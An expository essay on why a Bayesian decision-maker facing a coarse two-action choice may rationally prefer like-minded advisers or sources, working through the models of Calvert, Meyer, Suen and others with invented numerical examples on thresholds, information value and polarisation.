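# Why a rational reader may prefer like-minded sources when the decision is coarse

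## What makes a source worth consulting before a choice between two actions

Selective exposure is the habit of choosing sources that agree with what one already believes, as when a conservative reads conservative newspapers or a patient keeps going back to the one doctor who was against surgery. Since the mid-1980s, a small number of economists and political scientists have argued that some of it is sensible, though commentators mostly treat it as a failing and blame it for echo chambers and conspiracy theories. Someone who has to choose between a few actions, and who hears only a short verdict from each source, has different needs from someone who wants an accurate picture of the world, and a like-minded source can serve her best. The models behind this claim share a few tools, which one small example can introduce.

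### Beliefs and the point at which they change an action

Suppose a woman must decide whether to leave her job for an offer from a young company. She does not know whether the company will last the year or fold. This unknown fact is the *state*, which is R if the company will last and L if it will fold. She has two *actions*, r (take the offer), which is right in state R, and l (stay put), which is right in state L. Before asking anyone, she gives R a probability of 0.8, her *prior*. After hearing a report, she will give R some other probability, her *posterior*.

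Bayes' rule fixes how she should get from prior to posterior, and it is easiest in odds. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1 on R. She multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing this report in state R divided by the probability of hearing it in state L:

P(R | report) / P(L | report) = [P(report | R) / P(report | L)] × [P(R) / P(L)]

If a friend is three times as likely to praise a sound company as a failing one, the friend's praise raises a reader's odds that the company is sound from 4:1 to 12:1, or from a probability of 0.8 to about 0.92. The starting odds matter as much as the report. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a medical condition that one person in a hundred has, and a test that comes out positive for 95% of people who have it and 5% of those who don't. A positive result multiplies the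 odds of having the condition by 19, from 1:99 to 19:99, so the patient is still far more likely to be healthy than ill.

A belief is not yet a decision. Let B be what the woman loses by staying put when the company would have lasted (l in state R), and C what she loses by joining a company that folds (r in state L). If she gives R probability p, taking the offer costs her (1 − p)C on average and staying costs her pB. She should take it when pB is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

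p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is her *action threshold*, the probability of R at which she switches from l to r. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. If joining a doomed company would be three times as bad as missing a good one, it is 0.75.

Doctors know the same formula as the treatment threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the expression above with H in place of C. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives two examples. Malaria kills quickly, so a doctor may treat it on a modest suspicion, but she will want near certainty before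 starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung. The formula describes what a decision-maker ought to do, and Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds tend to be implausibly far from the ones doctors use in practice.

### When a report is worth something

Liang defines the *value of information* as the difference between how well the woman expects to do if she hears a report and then picks whichever action looks better, and how well she expects to do if she acts on her prior alone. A report can therefore change her belief and still have no value.

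Suppose a reader will accept a job offer if she is more than 0.5 confident that it is the better choice. If Sam recommends the job, her confidence rises to 0.9, and if he advises against it, her confidence falls to 0.6. She takes the job either way, as she would have without asking, so Sam's advice is informative but useless to her. Ralph is useful because his advice can change her decision. His recommendation would raise her confidence only to 0.86, but his advice to stay in her current job would lower it to 0.31, and she would stay.

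To put a number on Ralph one needs to know how he behaves in each state. Say that he recommends the job 96% of the time when the company will last and 64% of the time when it will fold. Out of 100 such decisions the company is sound in 80, so by always taking the offer she gets 80 right. If she follows Ralph, he talks her out of about 7 doomed companies (36% of 20) and out of about 3 sound ones (4% of 80). She gains 4 right decisions in 100. More generally, for a reader who would otherwise choose r, following a source is worth

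(1 − p) × C × P(advises l | L) − p × B × P(advises l | R)

The term before the minus sign counts the mistakes the source saves her from, and the term after it counts the mistakes the source leads her into. When the total is negative, she should ignore the source, so its value to her is zero. Sam recommends sound companies 75% of the time and failing ones a third of the time. Following him would spare her 13 bad moves in 100 but make her miss 20 good ones, so she should ignore him even though he catches nearly twice as many failing companies as Ralph does.

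Repeating an accurate test may also fail to improve a decision. In an exercise by Liang, two states are equally likely at first and a test is right three times in four. A second, independent run doesn't help the reader choose. If the results agree, she makes the guess she was already going to make, and if they conflict, she is back at even odds and either guess is equally good. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) state the general condition in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* For someone guessing between two states, a source creates value only if it will sometimes make her guess against her prior.

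The value of consulting a source never drops below zero because the reader can always disregard what she hears. I. J. Good published the well-known proof in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. But reading takes time, so the reader has to choose among sources that would each be worth a little if reading them took none.

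### What "bias" means here

Ralph recommends the job more often than Sam does, both when the company is sound and when it is failing. In this literature, *bias* means only how often a source favors one side. Ralph's bias doesn't fool the person he advises, because she knows his habits and allows for them. His usual recommendation to take the job therefore barely changes her beliefs, while a rare recommendation against it changes them a lot.

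She cannot even expect Ralph to move her belief in his direction on average. She thinks he will recommend the job with probability 0.896 and advise against it with probability 0.104. Weighted by those chances, her two posteriors average 0.896 × 0.857 + 0.104 × 0.308 = 0.8, which is her prior. Sam recommends the job two times in three, and her posteriors after hearing him average ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.6, which is also 0.8. The same holds for every source and every prior, because if she could foresee that a report would on balance make her more confident, she should be more confident now. Che and Mierendorff (2018) warn at the outset of *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* that no source can systematically bias a Bayesian (someone who updates by Bayes' rule), and that they use "bias" only for how often a source's signals favour one state.

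That average is based on her own beliefs. An onlooker who knew that the company was doomed would expect Ralph to improve her beliefs, since her posterior averages 0.66 in that state, well below 0.8. So a source that leans towards R still moves her towards L on average when L is true.

The harm comes from misreading the lean. Charness and colleagues define lean by the effect of such a misreading, following Gentzkow and colleagues. Two sources must offer the same possible reports, and those reports must rank the same way as evidence for R. Source X then leans further towards R than source Y if a reader who hears X but believes she is hearing Y would come away with a higher belief in R. If the woman mistook Ralph for Sam, her belief would average 0.87 instead of 0.8. Relative to her prior, Ralph is *own-biased*, or like-minded, because he leans towards the state she finds likelier. He is *opposite-biased*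 to a colleague who thinks the company will probably fold.

So it matters a good deal whether the reader knows which source each report comes from. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner who sees each report together with its source and a learner who sees only the report, as happens with average ratings or a machine-written summary. A wider spread of sources, with the average source unchanged, makes the first learner better informed but doesn't help the second. In the simplest setting, with two states, two possible reports and no source that points the wrong way, the second learner can catch up by hearing more reports. How many more she needs depends on how close the average source is to pure noise.

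### Coarse reports

A source can favor one recommendation without saying anything false. Suppose that Ralph looks at the company's accounts and its order book. Each looks healthy with probability 0.8 if the company will last and 0.4 if it will fold, independently of the other. He can find two healthy signs, two bad ones, or one of each, but he can only recommend for or against the job. He recommends it when the signs are mixed, so he advises against it only when both are bad. As in the figures above, this happens 4% of the time for a sound company (0.2 × 0.2) and 36% of the time for a failing one (0.6 × 0.6).

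Leo studies the same accounts and order book but resolves mixed cases the other way. He recommends the job only if both signs are healthy, which happens 64% of the time for a sound company and 16% of the time for a failing one. Neither man has lied or missed anything. If either gave the woman his findings, she could decide for herself how to treat mixed cases and would not care which man she asked.

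Sources give the reader a *coarse report*, a message with few possible values, such as a recommendation, that hides the evidence behind it. The report depends on where the source draws the line between the two actions as well as on his evidence. Charness and colleagues call this "bias by filtering", the bias that comes from selection when a source can send only a few different signals.

### Why no ranking suits every reader

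Whether Ralph or Leo is the better source depends on who consults them. Leo's recommendation would raise the woman's probability from 0.8 to 0.94, and his advice to stay would lower it to 0.63. Both are above her threshold of 0.5, so she would take the job regardless, and Leo is as useless to her as Sam. Her colleague has the same offer and the same threshold, but his prior is 0.3, so he will stay unless a source changes his mind. Ralph's recommendation raises his probability only to 0.39, so he would still stay, but Leo's raises it to 0.63, and he would take the job. By the same arithmetic as before, Leo is worth 8 extra right decisions in 100 to him, and Ralph is worth none.

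In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source is better than another for everybody. He called a source an "experiment", and experiment X is more informative than experiment Y if, whatever decision a person faces, she can achieve with X any expected losses she could achieve with Y. This is equivalent to Y being a *garbling* of X, meaning that someone with X's report could produce Y's by adding random noise or discarding part of it. Charness and colleagues use such a pair as a control in their experiment. Two computerised advisers report the colour of a ball, and both always report orange when it is orange. When it is green, one reports green 70% of the time and the other only 30%. Randomly changing four in seven of the better adviser's green reports to orange reproduces the worse adviser exactly, so nobody has a reason to prefer the worse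 one.

Blackwell showed that, when there are two states, yes-or-no sources can be compared by the two posteriors each can produce from even odds. Source X is better than source Y for every reader only if X's lower posterior is at least as low as Y's and its higher posterior is at least as high. Ralph's posteriors are 0.1 and 0.6, and Leo's are 0.3 and 0.8. Ralph can lower a reader's belief further and Leo can raise it further, so neither is better for every reader.

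When two sources lean opposite ways, usually neither is better for every reader, because a readiness to recommend makes a source's recommendations weak evidence and its warnings strong evidence. A source that recommended every sound company and only one failing company in a hundred would be better than Leo for any reader, whichever way it leaned. But when two sources are of roughly similar quality, each tends to make fewer of the errors that the other makes more often. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that with two states the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. Ralph warns against 4% of sound companies and recommends 64% of failing ones, while Leo warns against 36% and recommends 16%. Which record is preferable depends on how likely the reader thinks each state is and how much each mistake would hurt them.

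Blackwell's own application also ranked some sources but not others. A statistician knows how common two traits are in a population and wants to find out whether they are independent or overlap to some specified degree. She can sample people who have the first trait, people who lack it, people who have the second, or people who lack the second. If having the first trait is the rarest of these four characteristics, sampling people who have it is best for any purpose. In general, neither sampling people who have the second trait nor sampling people who lack it is better than the other for every purpose.

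*Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's order "quite demanding" and proposes a looser one that ranks more pairs of sources. The looser order measures how useful a source is to someone who faces a changing state and can repeat the same experiment many times before deciding. A woman who has one verdict from Ralph and an offer that expires on Friday can't repeat the experiment that way.

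## 1985 to 1991: the biased adviser and the biased contest

### Selective exposure as self-defence

Psychologists had an unflattering explanation for why people seek out advisers like Ralph long before anyone modelled the habit as sensible. According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people who have committed themselves to a belief or a choice feel discomfort when they meet evidence against it, so they look for support and avoid challenges. In an early test in 1961, Adams asked mothers whether genes or environment mattered more for a child's development, then let them choose between a speech for each view. They overwhelmingly chose the speech they already agreed with.

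Freedman and Sears reviewed 14 research reports in 1965 and found that laboratory results contradicted Festinger's theory about as often as they supported it. They thought people outside the laboratory mostly hear agreeable things because agreeable things surround them. Two reviews in the mid-1980s, by Cotton and by Frey, found more support for the theory, at least among people strongly committed to their views. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) recounts this history, pools the studies and finds a moderate preference for agreeable information, of 0.36 standard deviations. The preference was weaker when people had just received support for their view or when the issue didn't touch their values, and it reversed when the opposing information would help them reach a goal. For instance, people who expect to take part in a debate choose more of the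 other side's arguments because they will have to answer them.

In the usual experiment, participants make a decision or state an opinion before they choose what to read. Unless they can still change course, no report can improve their decision, so a preference for agreement can't be a search for useful advice. These experiments are good evidence about defensiveness but little evidence about a woman whose job offer is still open. Psychologists have still treated this preference as a fault. *A New Look at Selective-Exposure Effects*, a later review, reports that it harms the quality of people's decisions.

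### Calvert's adviser

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, considers a decision-maker who maximises expected utility. Her own knowledge is imperfect, and the advice she can get takes effort to obtain and absorb and may be wrong. Calvert concludes that under certain reasonable circumstances she should practise selective exposure, or "bolstering", by choosing a like-minded adviser, even if he charges as much as the others and she takes no pleasure in being agreed with.

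Later authors have restated Calvert's model in simpler terms. In *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, Letterie and Swank (1997) describe a policy maker who must decide whether to undertake a project of uncertain benefit and can consult advisers with different predispositions towards it. They analyse the adviser as a player in a game, which Calvert does not.

An example with invented figures, not Calvert's, shows how the result arises. The woman with the job offer still has a prior of 0.8 and an action threshold of 0.5, so without advice she is right 80 times in 100. Nora, a neutral adviser, is right 70% of the time whether the company is sound or failing. Her verdict moves the woman's probability to 0.90 or 0.63, both above the threshold, so like Sam's verdict it never changes the decision.

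Omar favors young companies. He always recommends the job when the company will last, but when it will fold, he warns the woman only 40% of the time. On an equal mix of sound and failing companies, he would be right 70% of the time, the same as Nora. In 92 cases out of 100 he recommends the job, which raises the woman's probability that the company will last to 0.87, and she takes the job as she would have without his advice. In the other 8 he tells her to stay put, and she is right to do so because he never says that about a sound company. These unexpected warnings account for the whole rise in her accuracy from 80% to 88%. Nora would have to be right more than 80% of the time for her warnings to change the woman's decision, and 88% of the time to match Omar.

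Pia has the opposite bias to Omar. She always warns against failing companies, but she also warns against 60% of sound ones. After a warning from Pia, the woman's probability that the company is sound falls only to 0.71, so she would take the job anyway. The table gives the share of right decisions for people with different priors who make the best use of each adviser.

| Prior for R | No advice | Nora (neutral) | Omar (leans towards r) | Pia (leans towards l) |
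|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

With these figures, anyone who leans at all does best with the adviser who leans the same way. The example is simpler than real life because Omar's warnings are conclusive. But Ralph sometimes warns against sound companies, and he still improved the woman's decisions by 4 in 100.

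Oliveros and Várdy (2013), in *Demand for Slant*, find the same pattern with newspapers whose endorsements are never conclusive, though allowing voters to abstain complicates it. Their liberal paper endorses the liberal candidate 75% of the time when the liberal is better, and the conservative 65% of the time when the conservative is better. For the conservative paper, the two percentages are swapped. Suppose a voter gives the conservative a 0.3 chance of being the better candidate. If the liberal paper endorses the conservative, that probability rises to 0.53 and she switches her vote, but the same endorsement from the conservative paper raises it only to 0.48. When everyone has to vote, voters who put the probability between 0.28 and 0.5 read the liberal paper, and those who put it between 0.5 and 0.72 read the conservative one. Voters with stronger views read neither, because neither paper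 could change their vote.

A rational voter who prefers like-minded sources and one of Festinger's dissonance-avoiders may well subscribe to the same newspaper. They differ on the rare occasions when it endorses the other side. The rational voter should then change her vote, while the dissonance-avoider will look for a reason to dismiss the editorial. So we can't tell from what people read which type is more common.

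Hart and colleagues found that people who were confident in their views had a weaker preference for agreeable information, which fits the rational account badly. In Calvert's kind of model, a reader with a stronger prior needs a source that leans further her way, until her prior is so strong that no source can change her decision and she stops reading. This is a loose test, since some of the studies used general anxiety as a measure of confidence or manipulated confidence by giving people false feedback about their judgment.

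### Tilting the last contest

An employer who must promote one of two workers and sees only which did better at each task gets reports as coarse as Omar's. But she can often choose which worker a contest favours, for instance by giving one a better mentor or an easier assignment. Meyer (1991), in *Learning from Coarse Information*, showed that the last contest before the decision should favour whoever is ahead.

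A biased contest can help an employer for the same reason that Omar was useful, though it looks unfair. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that one of two workers, Anna and Ben, is abler by half a point, and that the difference in their luck on any one task is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The abler worker then wins a fair contest 69% of the time. If Anna wins the first contest, a second fair contest is of no use to the employer, like the repeated test in Liang's exercise.

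If Anna gets a head start of 0.8 points in the second contest, she will probably win it, and the employer learns little from that. But if Ben wins despite the handicap, he is the more able worker with probability 0.64, and the employer should promote him. With the head start, the employer picks the more able worker 74% of the time instead of 69%.

Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2022), in *Selecting the Best when Selection is Hard*, calculate how big the head start should be. The best head start leaves the employer indifferent between Anna and Ben if the second contest ends in a draw. After Anna's first win, the odds are 2.24 to 1 that she is more able. If the gap in ability is half a point, a draw with a head start of β points multiplies the odds in Ben's favour by e^β. This cancels the evidence from Anna's win when β is the natural logarithm of 2.24, or about 0.81.

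The employer needs a fixed head start because she sees who won but not by how much. Drugov and colleagues show that if she could see the margins, and both contests depended equally on ability, she should promote the worker with the higher total, which amounts to giving Anna a head start equal to her first winning margin. They also find that the fixed head start shouldn't disappear when luck matters much more than ability. In the example, as the gap between the workers shrinks to zero, the best head start falls only to 0.80, the average margin that luck alone would produce between equals.

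The rule for earlier contests is less simple. Meyer finds that the employer should favour the leader in every period if she learns as much from well-tilted results as she would from exact margins. In other settings she may do better to favour the early loser, or to tilt a contest between two workers she rates equally. A tilt may also reduce the promotion chances of the worker it favours. The likely reason is that an early contest can help by making a later one more revealing, even if it doesn't change the decision by itself. Drugov and colleagues add that giving a randomly chosen worker a head start in the first contest gains nothing if the second head start must be the same size whoever wins. So tilting a contest between equals seems to help only if the employer can treat a win with help differently from a win without it.

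The method can disadvantage workers whose luck comes late. In *Selecting the Best*, Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026) allow workers to choose how hard they try, and the employer still favours the first winner when noise far outweighs ability. If luck follows a normal distribution or one with thinner tails, a worker who is lucky early and unlucky later is then more likely to be promoted than one who is unlucky early and lucky later. They also find that early luck matters more when the employer sees only rankings. A reader who picks sources to match her current lean runs a similar risk, because a lean she acquired by accident will influence what she reads next.

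A firm may also favour early winners only to motivate its employees, without trying to learn anything about them. In Meyer (1992), *Biased Contests and Moral Hazard*, the two employees are identical, and the employer biases the second contest towards the winner of the first because competing for that advantage makes both work harder at the start.

### Unexpected advice in foreign policy

Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where the conventional view is that good advisers are neutral. If a defence minister who nearly always favours force advises against a strike, the president has reason to think that something is badly wrong with the plan. Myers argues that such a warning matters most to leaders who will be held to account for foreign policy mistakes, and that a neutral adviser can't provide it. The second claim is too strong,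 because a neutral adviser who was right 95% of the time could also change the president's mind. Biased advisers have the advantage only over neutral ones of roughly the same quality. Myers's three historical cases illustrate how an unexpected recommendation can work, but not how often it does.

The president also has to know which way the minister leans. People often infer this from the job ("where you stand depends on where you sit"), expecting diplomats to favour diplomacy and soldiers to favour force. *Informing the Leader*, a study of documents from top-level US security deliberations in Cold War crises, reports evidence that this expectation is wrong during crises. If so, a general's advice to show restraint may not be surprising, and a president who treats it as surprising will give it too much weight.

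### Advisers who want a particular answer

Omar's warnings are useful only because he gives them when he sees trouble. If he earned a fee every time someone joined a young company, he might never warn anyone, and his recommendations would then be uninformative. The main objection to applying Calvert's result to real advisers is that they have interests of their own, and nobody can check most of what they say.

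Letterie and Swank treat advice as "cheap talk", messages that are free to send. In their model, a project is worth p plus an unknown amount to the policy maker, and a plus the same amount to the adviser. The adviser knows the amount but can only call the project good or bad. If p is 0.4 and the amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, then without advice she goes ahead and expects 0.40. An adviser with no predisposition (a = 0) raises that to 0.45. One who shares her enthusiasm (a = 0.4) raises it to 0.49, as much as she would get if she knew the amount herself, because he calls the project bad exactly when she would want to drop it. If his a is below −0.2, he objects so readily that she ignores him. An adviser with an a of 0.8 is too enthusiastic, and is worth only as much as the neutral one. So the best adviser shares both the direction and the strength of her lean.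 Since he wants what she wants, he also has no reason to lie.

She may still want a less like-minded adviser if she has to persuade other people. Letterie and Swank show that when a sceptical parliament must approve the project, she should sometimes give up some information by choosing an adviser closer to parliament's view, whose endorsement will carry more weight there. Bias can also come from those who supply the information. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) derives an equilibrium in which a sufficiently biased policymaker receives information biased in her direction, so a leader surrounded by agreement may not have sought it.

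Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult one adviser close to her own views, another who is better informed but more biased, or both, at a cost for each. Unlike the woman with the job offer, this leader chooses a point on a scale. She has no threshold to cross, so every credible report moves her action a little, and an adviser's similar views help her only by keeping the adviser honest.

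Suppose an adviser wants the leader's choice to be higher than she does by an amount b, and he has seen evidence for a low number. If he tells the truth, her choice will be b below his ideal. If he lies, her choice will rise by some amount Δ, to Δ − b above his ideal. He therefore tells the truth as long as b is less than half of Δ. On a scale from 0 to 1, if everyone's evidence is equally good, a lone adviser's report shifts her choice by 1/4, so he is honest if b is below 0.125. If she also consults a second honest adviser, each report shifts her choice by only 1/5, and the limit falls to 0.1. An adviser with a b of 0.11 would therefore tell the truth if he were the only adviser, but not if there were a second.

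Migrow and colleagues find that a leader's best choice of advisers depends on how biased the better-informed one is. When both advisers have small biases, she consults both. As the expert's bias grows, she drops the less competent ally who agrees with her, because his presence would tempt the expert to lie. If the expert's bias grows further, she can't trust him even alone, so she consults only the ally. They use this to explain why new leaders often replace the career officials they inherit. If a leader later finds that those officials are closer to her views than she thought, she can consult them alongside her own loyalists.

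## 2004 to 2008: sources that report only a verdict

Calvert's argument doesn't explain where an adviser's bias comes from. Omar had a habit of recommending every sound company and many failing ones. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, considers advisers who supply coarse information and differ in how readily they recommend an action. Vaccari (2024), in *Belief patterns with information processing*, describes the model's experts as seeing continuous data and turning it into a few possible recommendations. Like Ralph and Leo, such an expert can be completely honest and still lean one way because of where he draws the line. Suen asks what happens to people's beliefs when they choose advisers who draw the line where they would draw it themselves.

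### Advisers who draw a line

The following example is not Suen's but has the same elements. Suppose a single score s, between 0 and 1, sums up everything an adviser can find out about the young company. The score has density 2s if the company will last (state R) and 2(1 − s) if it will fold (state L). The likelihood ratio is s/(1 − s), so a score of 0.9 is nine times as likely from a company that will last as from one that will fold, and a score of 0.5 is equally likely from either.

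The adviser sees the score s but tells the woman only whether to take the job. He picks a cutoff t and recommends the job when s is above it. He therefore recommends a sound company with probability 1 − t² and a failing one with probability (1 − t)². An adviser with a low cutoff leans towards R, because even a fairly low score is enough for him to recommend the job. With a cutoff of 0.2, he recommends 96% of sound companies and 64% of failing ones, which were Ralph's figures. Leo's figures match a cutoff of 0.6.

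Now suppose the woman could see the score herself. Her odds on R would be p/(1 − p) × s/(1 − s), where p is her prior. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should take the offer when these odds are better than even, which happens when

s > 1 − p

With a prior of 0.8, she would set her cutoff at 0.2. She therefore wants an adviser with the same cutoff, who will recommend the job in exactly the cases in which she would have taken it after seeing the score. A person with a prior of 0.5 wants an adviser with a cutoff of 0.5, and a person with a prior of 0.3 wants one with a cutoff of 0.7.

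One can also work out how much she loses by asking somebody else. If she follows an adviser with cutoff t, her chance of deciding correctly is p(1 − t²) + (1 − p)(2t − t²), which rearranges to

p + (1 − p)² − (t − (1 − p))²

The first term is how often she is right without advice, and the second is how much the evidence would add if she used it perfectly. The third is the penalty for a mismatch, the square of the distance between the adviser's cutoff and her own. For the woman with the job offer, perfect use of the evidence adds 0.04 to 0.80. With a neutral adviser, whose cutoff is 0.5, the penalty is 0.09, so she does better to ignore him and stays at 0.80.

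| Adviser's cutoff | Recommends a sound company | Recommends a failing company | Her belief in R after "take it" | Her belief in R after "stay" | Share of right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| She sees s herself | – | – | – | – | 0.84 |

Suen's explanation is that only strong evidence can overturn a strong prior, so a reader with a strong prior gains little from an adviser who needs only weak evidence to recommend against her inclination. Pia's advice was of little use for this reason, since she warned against most sound companies.

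An adviser's cutoff doesn't have to match the woman's exactly. Any cutoff below 0.4 improves her decisions a little, and advisers at 0.1 and 0.3 both bring her to 0.83. A like-minded adviser can also be more useful than a neutral one who knows more. Suppose a neutral adviser sees two independent scores for the same company and recommends whichever action they jointly favour. He is right five times in six, whichever state is true. He is worth consulting, since 0.833 is more than 0.80, but the woman still does slightly better with Ralph, who has seen only one score.

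If advisers reported the score, the woman would apply her own cutoff and be right 84% of the time whichever adviser she asked, as she is with Ralph. In this model, the preference for like-minded sources therefore arises only when sources report a verdict without the evidence. A reader who can easily get the evidence should care about its quality and can ignore the lean of whoever collected it.

For this decision, Ralph's verdict is as good as the score, but for other decisions it isn't. A score of 0.25 would leave the woman's belief at 0.57, and a score of 0.95 would raise it to 0.99, but Ralph says "take it" in both cases and she ends up at 0.86. If she later wants to be 95% sure before putting her savings into the company's shares, she can't tell from his recommendation whether the score would have made her that sure. Someone who expects to use what she learns for several decisions loses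 more from coarse reports than someone who faces only this one.

A like-minded adviser also need not give R the same probability as the reader. The two only need to have the same action threshold, which depends on the stakes as well. A man might think the company is equally likely to last or fold, but regret missing a good job four times as much as joining a doomed company. His action threshold is 0.2, so he wants a cutoff of 0.2 and should also ask Ralph. Ralph will recommend the job to him 80% of the time, which raises his belief in R from 0.5 to 0.6. He therefore usually ends up more confident that the choice he was keen on is right. Suen says that a preference for like-minded advisers can produce "self-serving beliefs", and this may be one way it happens. The man hasn't deceived himself, because in the other 20% of cases his belief falls to 0.1, which keeps the average at 0.5.

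### How a lean sustains itself

The woman expects Ralph to say "take it" 89.6% of the time. If the company is going to fold, he will still say it 64% of the time. So the adviser who is most useful to her will usually tell her what she already thought, even when she is wrong. In Suen's account, biased beliefs perpetuate themselves because a person picks advisers whose verdicts seldom go against her prior, so the advice she receives is likely to reinforce it.

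Whether the woman seeks a second report depends on how much time it takes. After Ralph's recommendation her belief in R is 0.857, and she would now want an adviser with a cutoff of 0.143, a little more favourable to young companies than Ralph. By the formula above, a report from this adviser on fresh evidence is worth 0.143², or about 0.02, half as much as the first report. Suppose she values the time each report takes at 0.03, on a scale where turning a wrong decision into a right one is worth 1. If she looks only one report ahead, she gets the first, hears what she expected, and stops. If the company is going to fold, she will have taken the job with more confidence than she started with, and nothing will prompt her to look again.

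An unexpected verdict makes her keep searching. If Ralph tells her to stay, her belief falls to 0.308, and the next report is worth about 0.095, more than twice as much as the first, so she will seek it. She stops searching after a verdict she expected, although she would like to be right in either case.

Suen says that the short-run bias can become perpetual when information is costly, and this happens in the example. If the company will fold, 64% of women in this position stop after one report from Ralph, the like-minded adviser, and mistakenly take the job. But all of them would have taken it with no adviser, or after a single report from a neutral one, because his warning would leave their belief at 0.57 and they would take the job anyway. Among people who hear only one verdict, the like-minded adviser leaves many permanently wrong, but fewer than the alternatives do.

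When reports are free, the woman never has to stop consulting advisers, and the only problem is that she learns slowly. Suppose she moves after each verdict to the adviser who suits her new belief, and each adviser looks at fresh evidence. As long as the verdicts keep agreeing with her, one divided by the probability she gives to L rises by exactly 2 each time. It starts at 5 and reaches 25 after ten verdicts, so her odds on R have gone from 4 to 1 to only 24 to 1. If she had seen the ten scores instead, the odds on the true state would typically have grown by a factor of about 2.7 with each score, or more than 20,000 in all.

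She learns slowly because every recommendation leads her to an adviser who warns less often than the last. If the company is doomed, the first ten advisers still have a 15% chance of all recommending it. The chance of hearing only recommendations is roughly inversely proportional to the number of reports. A warning is certain to come eventually, but the average wait for the first one is infinite. Suen writes that "the learning process is prolonged", which if anything understates the delay in this case.

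The woman would learn faster in the long run if she stayed with Ralph. The chance that he recommends a doomed company ten times in a row is about 1%. But someone who looks only one report ahead has no reason to stay with him. After two of his recommendations her odds are 9 to 1, and a warning from him would bring them back to exactly even, so his third verdict can't improve her decision. Che and Mierendorff describe the models of Calvert, Suen and several later authors as "largely static", meaning that the reader can't plan a sequence of sources. Their own theory covers choosing sources over time.

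### Two readers, one piece of evidence

Suppose the woman's brother has the same offer and believes the company will probably fold. He gives R a probability of 0.2. He wants an adviser with a cutoff of 0.8 and finds one. Both advisers look at the same score for the company.

If the score is above 0.8, both advisers recommend the job, and if it is below 0.2, both advise against it. If it falls in between, the woman hears "take it" and her brother hears "stay". This happens with probability 0.60, whether the company is sound or failing. The woman's belief then rises from 0.8 to 0.857 and her brother's falls from 0.2 to 0.143, which widens the gap between them from 0.60 to 0.71. The shared evidence is therefore more likely than not to polarise them, even though neither has made an error of reasoning and neither adviser has hidden anything he was supposed to report.

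The other 40% of the time, one of them is surprised. If both advisers recommend the job, the woman's belief rises to 0.857, her brother's rises from 0.2 to 0.692, and the gap shrinks to 0.16. Averaged over all scores, the gap falls from 0.60 to 0.49. The gap usually widens slightly, but it sometimes shrinks so much that the evidence brings them closer on average. Someone who surveyed many such pairs after one report would find most of them further apart, and could easily conclude that the evidence had done harm.

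The gap widens because the reports are coarse. If the woman and her brother both saw the score, their beliefs would always move in the same direction, and in this example the gap could never exceed 0.60. They could also reverse the widening by talking. Suppose her adviser said "take it" and his said "stay". By comparing notes, they can infer that the score lies between 0.2 and 0.8, which is equally likely in both states. Their beliefs then return to 0.8 and 0.2, and they lose the confidence that the two verdicts together don't support. She still takes the job and he still doesn't, because hearing the other's adviser would never change what either of them does.

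Suen concludes that the preference for like-minded advisers can lead to polarisation of opinion, and the example agrees for the typical pair. But the same split can arise when nobody chooses a source. Vaccari gives an example with two people who must guess whether A or B is true, starting at 0.7 and 0.3 for A. The same two-part signal is available to both. The first part is free and right 60% of the time. The second is right 80% of the time, but reading it costs a tenth of the prize for a correct guess. Suppose the first part favours A and the second favours B. After the first part, their beliefs in A are 0.78 and 0.39. The first person would pay at most 0.02 of the prize for the second part, because it would hardly improve her guess, while the other would pay up to 0.19. Only he reads on, and his belief falls to 0.14 while hers stays at 0.78.

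They have moved apart on the same evidence, and the first person has become more confident of A although the evidence as a whole favours B. This happens for the same reason that the woman stopped after Ralph's recommendation. Reading further is worth little to someone who has heard what she expected and a lot to someone who has been surprised. Vaccari connects this with a 1979 suggestion by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper that people accept agreeable evidence at face value and scrutinise disagreeable evidence harshly. In Vaccari's model a person does this without any wish to protect her opinion. An onlooker who saw only the beliefs and forgot that reading takes effort would attribute them to confirmation bias.

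In other models, polarisation comes from doubt about the sources. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen 2025, a different economist of the same surname) considers people who receive the same public signals but are uncertain, and disagree, about how biased those signals are. Their opinions can split and stay split, and in some cases longer exposure drives them further apart. But the woman and her brother know exactly where each adviser draws the line, so comparing notes is enough to end their disagreement.

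That knowledge matters a great deal once the reports accumulate. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, studies people who have limited capacity to process information and are trying to tell two theories apart. They do better by discarding weak evidence, but for some problems the remaining evidence then mostly favors the same theory, whichever one is true. People who understand how this filter works are not misled, but less sophisticated people form biased beliefs.

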